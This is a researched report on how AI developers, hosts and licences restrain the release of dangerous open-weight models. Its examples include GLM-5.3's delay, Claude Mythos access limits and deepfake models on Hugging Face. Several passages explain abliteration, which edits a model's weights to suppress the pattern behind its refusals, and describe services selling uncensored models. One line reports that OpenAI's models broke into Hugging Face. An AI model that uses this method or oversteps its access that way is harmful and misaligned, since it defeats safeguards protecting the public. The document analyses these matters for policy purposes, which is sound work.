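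In 2020, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI offered only as a service. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J that June and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in February 2022, arguing that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study. This is consistent with Leahy's restraint in 2019, since someone can hold back one model to support a norm and later decide that another adds little danger. But even Leahy, who had most visibly respected OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, did not make a general practice of leaving withheld models alone.

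### The delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the release off until later in the summer because of an unexpected research result that he thought would be worth the wait. On 11 July, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company published the model on 5 August, so the delay it attributed to safety lasted about three weeks.

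Other open developers kept releasing models. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the day of Altman's second announcement, and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 later that month. Both companies had presumably planned their releases already, and OpenAI hadn't asked anyone else to wait, so it would be unfair to say that they considered and rejected OpenAI's example.

A year later, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, copied the kind of testing that OpenAI had done. It tested its own models before publishing them by fine-tuning them to comply with harmful requests. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework. OpenAI had published its method, which made it easier for competitors to adopt.

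### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos has lasted much longer. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could prepare their defences before the model reached the public. This resembles responsible disclosure in software security, where the maker of a product hears about a flaw privately and has time to fix it.

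By August, Anthropic had settled on offering two versions. A Reuters report carried by The Standard describes Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

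A closed developer can keep using refusals to separate vetted users from everyone else because customers never hold the weights. An open developer cannot rely on this method, because people could modify the published weights to remove the refusals.

OpenAI, another closed laboratory, caught up almost at once when its GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in cyber ability that same April. Open developers had no model close to Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark, which Anthropic ran itself, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August. Z.ai had also held its model back. At least by that measure, the selected defenders had between four and five months before anyone could download a comparable model.

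### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay publishing the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company wrote in the model card that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner follows the subject closely, but he is not independent of Z.ai, because Concordia co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the company.

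The company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it had not expected the model to improve so much at turning those flaws into working attacks.

The delay also covered less than the announcement might suggest. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, and Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available at launch through coding subscriptions that started at $18 a month. For two weeks, Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 much as a closed developer would, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work. Users of OpenRouter and other platforms had meanwhile been trying an unidentified model called Ox Alpha, which Z.ai later confirmed was the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

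Z.ai published Flash's weights on 27 August and the full model's on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It had already acknowledged in a post on X, Axios reported, that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. By 6 September, Hugging Face's counter showed 410,074 downloads. Such counters include repeat and automated downloads, so probably far fewer people had a copy.

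### What two weeks could achieve

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay accomplished. Z.ai said it had strengthened the safeguards, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company could compare the model before and after.

The delay might also have given defenders time to fix flaws. Z.ai kept a public register of vulnerabilities found with its models, and noze's *GLM-5.3* examined it on 18 August. The register listed 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them rated critical or high, in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai and its partners had disclosed only 53. The other 2,383 were still under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to fix the software. Some may already have been fixed, but it seems unlikely that most were ten days later, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and look for the same flaws.

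If we assume that maintainers take three months on average to fix a flaw, and finish at a constant rate, they will fix about 14 percent of flaws within two weeks. Users then have to install the repairs. A two-week head start could help a security company that was ready to act immediately, but it would do much less for a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings.

The register also suggests that the model should not get credit for all these discoveries, since one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56 percent of them and university laboratories had submitted several hundred more. noze points out that the figures reflect a coordinated disclosure programme rather than a model working alone. Z.ai could continue such a programme after the release, because it does not depend on withholding weights. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which could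 help volunteers for whom a brief delay is too short.

### The new licence and the uncensored service

Z.ai attached a condition to the full GLM-5.3 model that it had not imposed on GLM-5.2. It released GLM-5.2 under the very permissive MIT licence, and SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits". GLM-5.3 has its own licence. Cornelißen explains that it still allows people to use, modify and sell the model, but large companies that host it for others must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This applies to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

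This could have a safety purpose, since the biggest cloud companies might serve a large share of the model's users. It also gives Z.ai some power over the companies best placed to undercut its service. The threshold fits a commercial motive at least as well as a safety one, because a small host with no safeguards can skip the review. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence without this condition, even though Anthropic's researchers later got a working exploit out of it for about $20.

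A small host soon offered the new model, GLM-5.3, with its safety guardrails removed. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes how the company sells access to this and other altered open-weight models, which customers can use in a web browser or connect to their own software. Devon, one of its founders, said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms find such models useful for simulated attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared such models to "sociopaths" and expected people to use them for harm.

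Abliteration.ai spares its users both the expensive machine needed to run a downloaded model and the risk that a commercial model will refuse their request. This weakens Cornelißen's argument that the release of GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier to misuse less than the headlines implied. He calculates that even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and the uncompressed one about 1,500. He argues that an attacker with that sort of hardware could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead.

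The company still has some of a closed developer's control, because it can see what customers ask for and close their accounts. It told TechCrunch that it was working on preventing violence, and it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. A careful attacker may prefer a private copy that nobody can monitor, but a less careful one could use this service, where any refusals Z.ai had added during its two weeks of work would make no difference.

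### Whether Z.ai was following Anthropic

There is reasonable evidence that Z.ai borrowed from Project Glasswing. It gave launch partners access first and promised to widen the group "through a consistent and responsible process", wording that Reuters said echoed Anthropic's. Wagner called the plan a kind of Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset. Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, arguing that a few closed companies should not control advanced defensive tools that small security teams and open-source developers also need. It followed Anthropic in giving defenders access first, but never accepted that the weights should be kept from the public.

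Two months earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government limited access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes the company as turning the restriction into a selling point. Z.ai was not especially cautious with GLM-5.2 either, since NIST, the US standards agency, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.ai's restraint in August was modest, but it was a considerable change from how the company had handled GLM-5.2.

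Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for Z.ai's two-week wait. Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, so a public show of caution could have helped Z.ai keep its access to American users. The company also had investors to consider. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, a Bloomberg report, put Z.ai's annual recurring revenue at $1 billion and its market value at roughly $80 billion, down from a peak of $137 billion. That report treated the wait as part of an ordinary product launch and gave no safety reason for it.

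Closed laboratories did not think the two-week delay was enough. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had a competing product to sell, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

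### How much of the wait was ordinary

Developers often announce a model before publishing its weights, and the gap may have nothing to do with safety. A fair measure of Z.ai's restraint is how much longer it waited than it or its competitors normally would.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights published | Safety reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | By 14 June | By 16 June | None known |
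| Inkling | 15 July | Same day | No wait |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July | After further testing | Testing unfinished |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | Late July, with 27 July as the target | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Unexpected cyber ability |

On 14 June, The Context found that customers could already use the hosted version of GLM-5.2, but its weights were not yet on Hugging Face. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that they were there two days later. Moonshot took about ten days to release the weights of Kimi K3. Z.ai's two-week wait with GLM-5.3 was therefore well over a week longer than its wait with GLM-5.2, but only about four days longer than Moonshot had planned to wait with no stated safety concern. We can't tell from the dates alone whether Z.ai held back the weights to test the model with security partners or to sell subscriptions, because it was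 doing both during those two weeks.

Commercial reasons can also lead a company to publish sooner. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot also published some of the software for running it. A long safety delay would be expensive for a company in that position.

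Other developers have held models back without giving safety as the reason. In 2025, Alibaba offered its largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service while publishing smaller ones, and the French company Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3. They most likely wanted something to sell. DeepSeek raised the prices of its V4 models by up to four times on 13 August 2026, the day before Z.ai's announcement. In Z.ai's own tests, a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about one point behind GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, but none of the open models tested came close to GLM-5.3 at exploiting them.

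Meta is harder to classify. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise safety concerns, so the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Its later decision to keep Muse Spark closed at first, while giving away a smaller model, fits that caution, but it also fits a plan to earn money from its best model. Restraint for commercial reasons can still keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for a while, but it gives other developers no safety reason to do the same, and it ends when the business plan changes.

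### A policy that need not end in open weights

Thinking Machines went further than Z.ai in principle. It published Inkling, its first open-weight model, under a permissive licence in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that it withheld the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The simplest explanation is that work on the smaller model was unfinished, since a company worried mainly about capability would have withheld the larger one. However, the smaller model is easier to run, which could make it more useful to an attacker with little money.

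The company tested both models internally on a broad range of harms and had four outside organisations examine them. It also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that these gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already gave. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. However, Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and saw almost nothing of interest in its account of the training data.

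For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access step by step. Defenders would first use the model through the company's service, and vetted defenders could then fine-tune it there. Approved safety researchers would get direct access to the model's internal workings. The public would use a monitored version before the company considered publishing the weights, and the company could stop at any step. Thinking Machines cites Project Glasswing as an example of early access for defenders, another sign that an open developer took ideas from a closed one.

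Thinking Machines sells the middle step as a service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune models whose weights stay on the provider's computers. The company argues that this preserves most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and withdraw access. That is plausible, but because the company sells this service, it would lose less than most open developers by not publishing weights.

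Thinking Machines has also not yet had to decide whether to hold back a model that customers want, and until it does hold one back, its policy is only a stated intention. Inkling was behind the frontier, and the company cleared it for release partly because people could already download comparable or stronger models. By that reasoning, every release by Moonshot or Z.ai makes the next release by Thinking Machines easier to justify. The company plans to publish a fuller framework, but it has not specified what evidence would move a model from one step to the next, or what would make it stop.

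### Moonshot's cut

The clearest sign of restraint by another open developer after August came from Moonshot. Constantin (2026) reports that on 23 October it released an upgraded model that it claimed rivalled the best American ones at coding (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. It had made no such claim for Kimi K3 three months earlier, although that model's cyber ability was well behind the frontier anyway.

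Moonshot limited what its model could do instead of delaying its release as Z.ai had, so the effect should outlast any two-week hold. If the coding claim is accurate, it would also suggest that developers can partly separate programming skill from hacking skill. Thinking Machines hopes for something similar but regards it as an open research question. Z.ai's experience had suggested that the two skills might grow together, though Z.ai had rewarded its model for finding flaws.

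Outsiders would need more than Moonshot's own claims to judge the result. They could run the same cyber tests on Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, then repeat them after malicious fine-tuning. A company with training environments like Z.ai's might be able to restore what Moonshot had left out, though a lone criminal probably could not.

Moonshot also may not have been following Z.ai. Anthropic had publicly criticised GLM-5.3 in September, and American officials had been talking about restricting Chinese models since July. Moonshot could reasonably have decided that a model with weaker hacking skills would be easier to sell abroad. Even so, two of the leading Chinese open developers had publicly limited a release over cyber risk within about ten weeks, and Wagner had known of no earlier example.

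Moonshot's decision probably gave little immediate protection, because anyone who wanted an open model for hacking could still download GLM-5.3. It would matter more if K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at hacking than GLM-5.3, or if the decision made the next developer more willing to do the same. Leahy had hoped to influence other developers in this way when he withheld his copy of GPT-2, two months before Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs.

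## Whether hosting platforms and licences enforce the community's own rules

Once a model is public, the site that hosts its files is the main place where the community can still act. Hugging Face, the dominant host, held more than 2.9 million models by July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). It also held 1.5 million Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in a browser.

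A host can set rules for uploads and delete the files or accounts that break them. It can also gate downloads by requiring users to log in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval. If a Space runs on the host's own machines, the host has much the same control over it as a closed developer, and could check both what users submit and what the model returns.

People keep the copies they already have, so taking a model down mainly makes it harder to find. This is likely to stop casual users more often than determined ones.

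### Hugging Face's rules and its Spaces

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. In mid-2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined how well Hugging Face's Spaces complied with that policy.

Bouchaud and Semenzin's report for the group describes three tests. In the first, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and used a language model to analyse the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Those that did check their output mostly used a free filter that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion.

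Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves could not make such images, so the researchers tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request for the same picture, but topless. The researchers did not try to trick the models, and seven of the nine produced the image.

The third test measured demand. The researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. They sorted the requests with an open-weight model and checked a subset by hand.

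| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 50 |

Women made up 95 percent of the people whom users tried to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable public figures. The researchers could not tell how many of the targets were real people.

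Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high. Users who got an error message might have reworded their requests and tried again, and the researchers could not count individuals because they had deliberately kept no record of accounts or addresses. People refused by commercial image editors may also turn to free tools like these. The experiment is still unusually direct evidence of misuse, because it recorded what people asked for instead of inferring it from downloads.

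### Hugging Face's response

WIRED, which covered the study on 28 July, reported that Hugging Face had not answered its questions about moderation. Some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, but it was unclear whether the inquiry was the reason.

Two days later Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. According to her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what the company had tried, how many Spaces it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She requested answers by 20 August.

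Paul Bouchaud, the study's lead researcher, told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a system. His group then built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce these images. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced on the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that the prototype had automatically identified offending Spaces. Detecting nudity is not enough, because some sexual images are consensual. The test must also establish that the person in the output is still recognisably the person in the original photograph, as Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery).

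The two sides are partly discussing different measures. Spaces contain code by many authors, and filtering every request to all of them might well be impractical. Testing the most popular image editors from time to time is a much smaller job, and the prototype is good evidence that Hugging Face could do it. An author could try to make a Space behave well only when it detected a test, but most of the authors in this study had not hidden anything.

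*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. From 2 December 2026, the European Union bans AI systems that are designed to make such images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as aimed at developers and users, which leaves a host's duties less clear.

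### Where Civitai's banned models went

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is a test of what happens when one host becomes stricter than another. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96 percent of the models, and the people targeted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

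Many such files are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that adjust a general image model to reproduce one person's appearance. The model's developer may never have intended this use.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed the decision and expected all 35,000 models in its study to disappear. The ban was voluntary in that no law required it, but Civitai was under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with this material.

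404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users started to organise on Discord, a chat service, before the ban was official. They downloaded models that Civitai was about to delete and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and someone wrote software to transfer them in batches. The users gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so that a search for a celebrity would not find them, and built a separate website to direct people to the right file.

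Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Using their list, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these on Hugging Face, at most about a tenth of those deleted. The count of re-uploaded models is a minimum, since the archivists were still working and could have used other hosts. Even so, the ban seems to have done more than move the models elsewhere, since many did not turn up on Hugging Face and those that did were harder to find by accident. People who knew about the archive's website were only slightly inconvenienced.

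*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models displaces the problem to less visible and less governable places. The disguised names fit the first half of that claim better than the second. Hugging Face is a large company with investors, a reputation and a policy that already forbade much of this material, so it should be easier to govern than an anonymous file-sharing site. (Gun designs had moved in the other direction, to a more permissive site, after the 3D-printing platform Thingiverse removed them.)

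Hugging Face took limited action on the new arrivals. It did not answer 404 Media, and its policy did not explicitly ban models that reproduce a real person's likeness. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models that clearly broke the rules, including one made to produce sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications, said staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open.

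By July 2025, that model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. It was there before Civitai's ban, so displacement from Civitai cannot explain everything that Hugging Face was failing to catch.

Transformer's follow-up in June 2026, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reports that most of the earlier uploaders still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. One user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face had just announced annualised revenue of $100 million, so it could presumably afford to search for such files itself.

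Civitai identified each model by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the Zurich researchers had the hashes of the deleted models. An exact copy has the same hash wherever someone uploads it, so Hugging Face could have started fairly simply by comparing new files with that list. An uploader could defeat the comparison by changing the file slightly.

### Models without refusals

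Models modified to stop refusing requests are a different problem, because the community does not agree that anyone should take them down. In 2026 TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models. To make one, someone typically compares a model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them, finds the pattern that marks a refusal, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. The procedure is well documented and does not need a large set of harmful examples.

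Models stripped of their refusals make up about 0.2 percent of the models on Hugging Face, which is still far too many for a norm against publishing them to be having much effect. These uploads also do not obviously violate the parts of Hugging Face's policy that the deepfake investigations relied on. Those parts cover deceptive or unlawful material and sexual content without consent, and a model that never refuses has not yet produced any content.

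Security research is the strongest reason for platforms to keep hosting models without refusals. People who test a company's defences have to imitate attackers, and an ordinary model may refuse to write a convincing phishing email or exploit code. Researchers who build filters need harmful examples to train them on, which a model without refusals can supply. OpenAI made non-refusing versions of gpt-oss for its own safety tests, so small laboratories and universities can reasonably say they need something similar.

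This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody. Hugging Face could gate the most capable stripped models and approve people who explain what they would use them for. That would burden independent researchers, and an approved user could leak a model, but it would probably still keep some casual users away.

It is hard to say how much harm a gate would prevent, because a count of uploads does not measure harm. The 6,000 uploads may include several compressed versions of the same model, and small, old models that would be little help to a criminal. Some people download stripped models to test security or to write violent fiction. Even a low count could include one very capable model that criminals used heavily. It would be more useful to know how capable the best stripped models are, and how often investigators of real attacks find that the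 attacker used one.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can also attach conditions to a model. Standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use the work for any purpose. A behavioural-use licence grants similar freedom to copy and modify but forbids certain uses, such as surveillance, malware or election interference. It normally requires anyone who shares a modified copy to pass on the same restrictions. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses), and Meta's licence for Llama has similar terms.

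These licences spread quickly at first. In late September 2022, only 0.54 percent of Hugging Face's model repositories used OpenRAIL, the version for openly shared models, according to a count cited in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found that by early 2024 RAIL licences were the second most common type on the site, and were especially popular for image models because Stable Diffusion had adopted them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of the models it reviewed had custom licences with use restrictions, and another 3.4 percent, Google's Gemma models, had a separate use policy. The three counts cover different sets of models, so they do not form a trend.

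A court might not uphold such terms. A copyright licence requires a copyright, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) doubts that developers have one in their models' weights or output. Even if the terms are a valid contract, someone who receives a model's output from another user never agreed to them. The paper points to a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney, not the models' developers, brought against companies that had modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images.

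A licence can still matter if a host chooses to act on it. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts that staff justified one removal by citing a clause against political uses, which the model had inherited from the licence of a project it depended on. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice were still available. Such inconsistent enforcement gives uploaders little idea of what the host will tolerate.

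### How many steps a restriction survives

A fine-tuned version of a restricted model inherits the model's abilities automatically, but its developer has to copy the licence terms by hand. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often developers copy them. They recorded 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from, including links created by fine-tuning, compression and merging (combining several models into one).

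A program looked for use restrictions in each model's licence by searching for prohibitions near words for particular harms. The team tested it on 200 licences that they had labelled separately. It found 91 percent of the restrictive licences, and 96 percent of those it flagged were restrictive. The team traced the descendants of 1,916 original models that carried restrictions, following 133,812 descendants through as many as ten generations.

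Visible evidence of a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, if all the originals have the restriction, the share of descendants that still show it after h generations would be 2^(−h/1.31), or about 59 percent after one generation, 35 percent after two and 20 percent after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied to each descendant. This was possible for only 38 percent of models after one generation. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 9 percent by the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon", because fewer than one model in five is auditable from there on. The name understates the problem, because most derivatives are only a few generations from an original, and even in the first generation an outsider usually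 could not tell which terms applied.

Most of this loss came from blank or missing licence information, which looks more like carelessness than defiance. But some modifiers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Among merged models with at least one restricted parent, this happened in 6.6 percent of those whose parents' terms conflicted and 4.5 percent of those whose parents' terms were all restrictive. The difference persisted when the team compared otherwise similar models, though it is small and the models' ages may explain part of it.

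For comparison, the team looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form. The average restrictiveness of licences there fell by more than half within two steps and then levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ, but it suggests that terms last longer when software records the connection between one work and the next.

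Hugging Face could require something similar, and Xu and colleagues simulated the options. Making each unlabelled model inherit its ancestors' terms had no effect on the horizon until the rule covered at least half of those models, because many belonged to families in which none of the ancestors had any stated terms. Requiring a declared licence for every model worked better. With licences declared for half of the unlabelled models, the horizon moved from 7 generations to an average of 8.5. With licences declared for three-quarters, it moved to 19.8, though that figure varied widely between simulations.

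Licence terms are lost even more often when a model becomes part of a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed models from Hugging Face into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that the applications kept machine-learning-specific licences only 4.2 percent of the time. It advises developers who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) defends behavioural-use clauses as an option for developers but accepts that someone still has to build ways to check whether users obey them.

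These studies measure licence paperwork, which does not show how people use the models. A company can use a model responsibly even if it has lost the licence text, and a criminal can ignore text that is still in place. Xu and colleagues note that a legal duty may persist after the public record of it has gone. But a careful company using a model three generations removed from the original may not know that the original developer prohibited its planned use.

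### Shared safety tools

Some groups are trying to make moderation easier instead of writing more rules. ROOST, a non-profit that began in 2025, offers platforms free, open-source safety tools. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content against any written policy a platform gives it. A small host could use the model to screen uploads or requests without building its own classifier.

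Cost can't fully explain missing safeguards, though. Stable Diffusion's filter was already free, yet nearly all the Spaces that AI Forensics examined used neither it nor anything similar. Filters slow an app down and sometimes block innocent pictures, and developers who leave them out face no penalty.

A project announced in 2026 focuses on the models themselves. TecnoAndroid reports that Base Labs, the research arm of the computing company Baseten, has joined Hugging Face and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. They plan to develop and publish methods for training safety into open-weight models, measuring how well it resists tampering, and monitoring models after release. The project has no results yet. Hugging Face could also run the tests on popular uploads and show the results beside the download button.

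## What developers say, sign and keep: interviews, pledges and audits

Volunteers who build open-source software often doubt that they can restrain anyone. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 members of a project that makes deepfake software, which replaces one person's face in a video with another's. They chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed the software's use for nonconsensual pornography, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most.

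The interviewees included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users. All were men, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years' experience with AI. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers also observed the project's chat server and code pages. Eleven volunteers on one project cannot represent companies such as Meta or Z.ai, and people may flatter themselves when describing their own ethics. But the interviewees' reasoning probably resembles that of many independent modifiers, and upload counts provide very little information about that group.

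### Why the volunteers felt they had no control

The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, a right free-software advocates call "Freedom 0". The licence also requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms. One leader complained that it left him unable to control misuse, though Widder and colleagues point out that he had helped choose it.

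By then the project could hardly change its licence, because it would have needed the consent of many anonymous past contributors. A company that owns its whole model has more freedom, as Z.ai showed when it gave GLM-5.3 a stricter licence than GLM-5.2. The project's volunteers did not want a change anyway. A moderator thought giving up open source would "kill the project" by driving away people who contributed ideas and free labour.

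The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify the videos as fake, but decided against both because anyone could delete the code. One leader also feared that users would move to a fork, a separately maintained copy, that had no filter, ethical guidelines or moderators. On this view, restraint does harm because it sends people to a less careful community. Civitai's later ban on models of real people only partly supports this fear, since most of the deleted files did not turn up on Hugging Face.

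Another participant thought restrictions would help even if people could remove them. He said that people who wanted to make abusive pornography mostly cared about the result, not how the software worked. Good programmers would remove a restriction, but it would stop many others.

Many participants also thought that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did, because the original algorithm was already circulating and competing programs existed. When discussing the software's likely use to influence an election, one leader said that those responsible would otherwise have found another app. He may have been right about that case, but if every developer reasons this way, each one's work gives the next another reason to think stopping is pointless. Widder and colleagues observe that halting the technology would have required many uncoordinated companies, states and volunteers to agree.

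### Refusing to help

The leaders did refuse technical support to people making pornography, and they banned those who asked for it. This had some effect because making a convincing deepfake took skill, and newcomers needed advice. It would have less effect on someone using a modern language model without refusals, since companies such as Abliteration.ai offer them through a web browser.

The leaders sometimes put improving the software ahead of enforcing the rule. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He tried not to look at those details, because the reports helped him fix bugs and he didn't think he could stop the users.

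Outside pressure prompted some of the project's restraint. After news reports linked the software to pornography, Google dropped the project from its search results and GitHub, which hosted the code, made visitors log in to see it. The leaders responded with public statements about acceptable use. They also removed pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login rule. They complained that a rival project, whose GitHub page linked to a pornography site, had apparently escaped such treatment. Platforms can therefore get volunteers to adopt rules they might not have adopted unprompted, but careful projects will resent the pressure if platforms don't also apply it to less careful ones.

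Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm from a program's faults and harm from its intended operation. One participant recalled that somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed-source deepfake app. Publishing the code makes a hidden miner easier to find, but it doesn't reveal who is using a working program to humiliate a former partner. The common argument that openness makes vulnerabilities visible, and so easier to fix, applies only to the first kind of harm.

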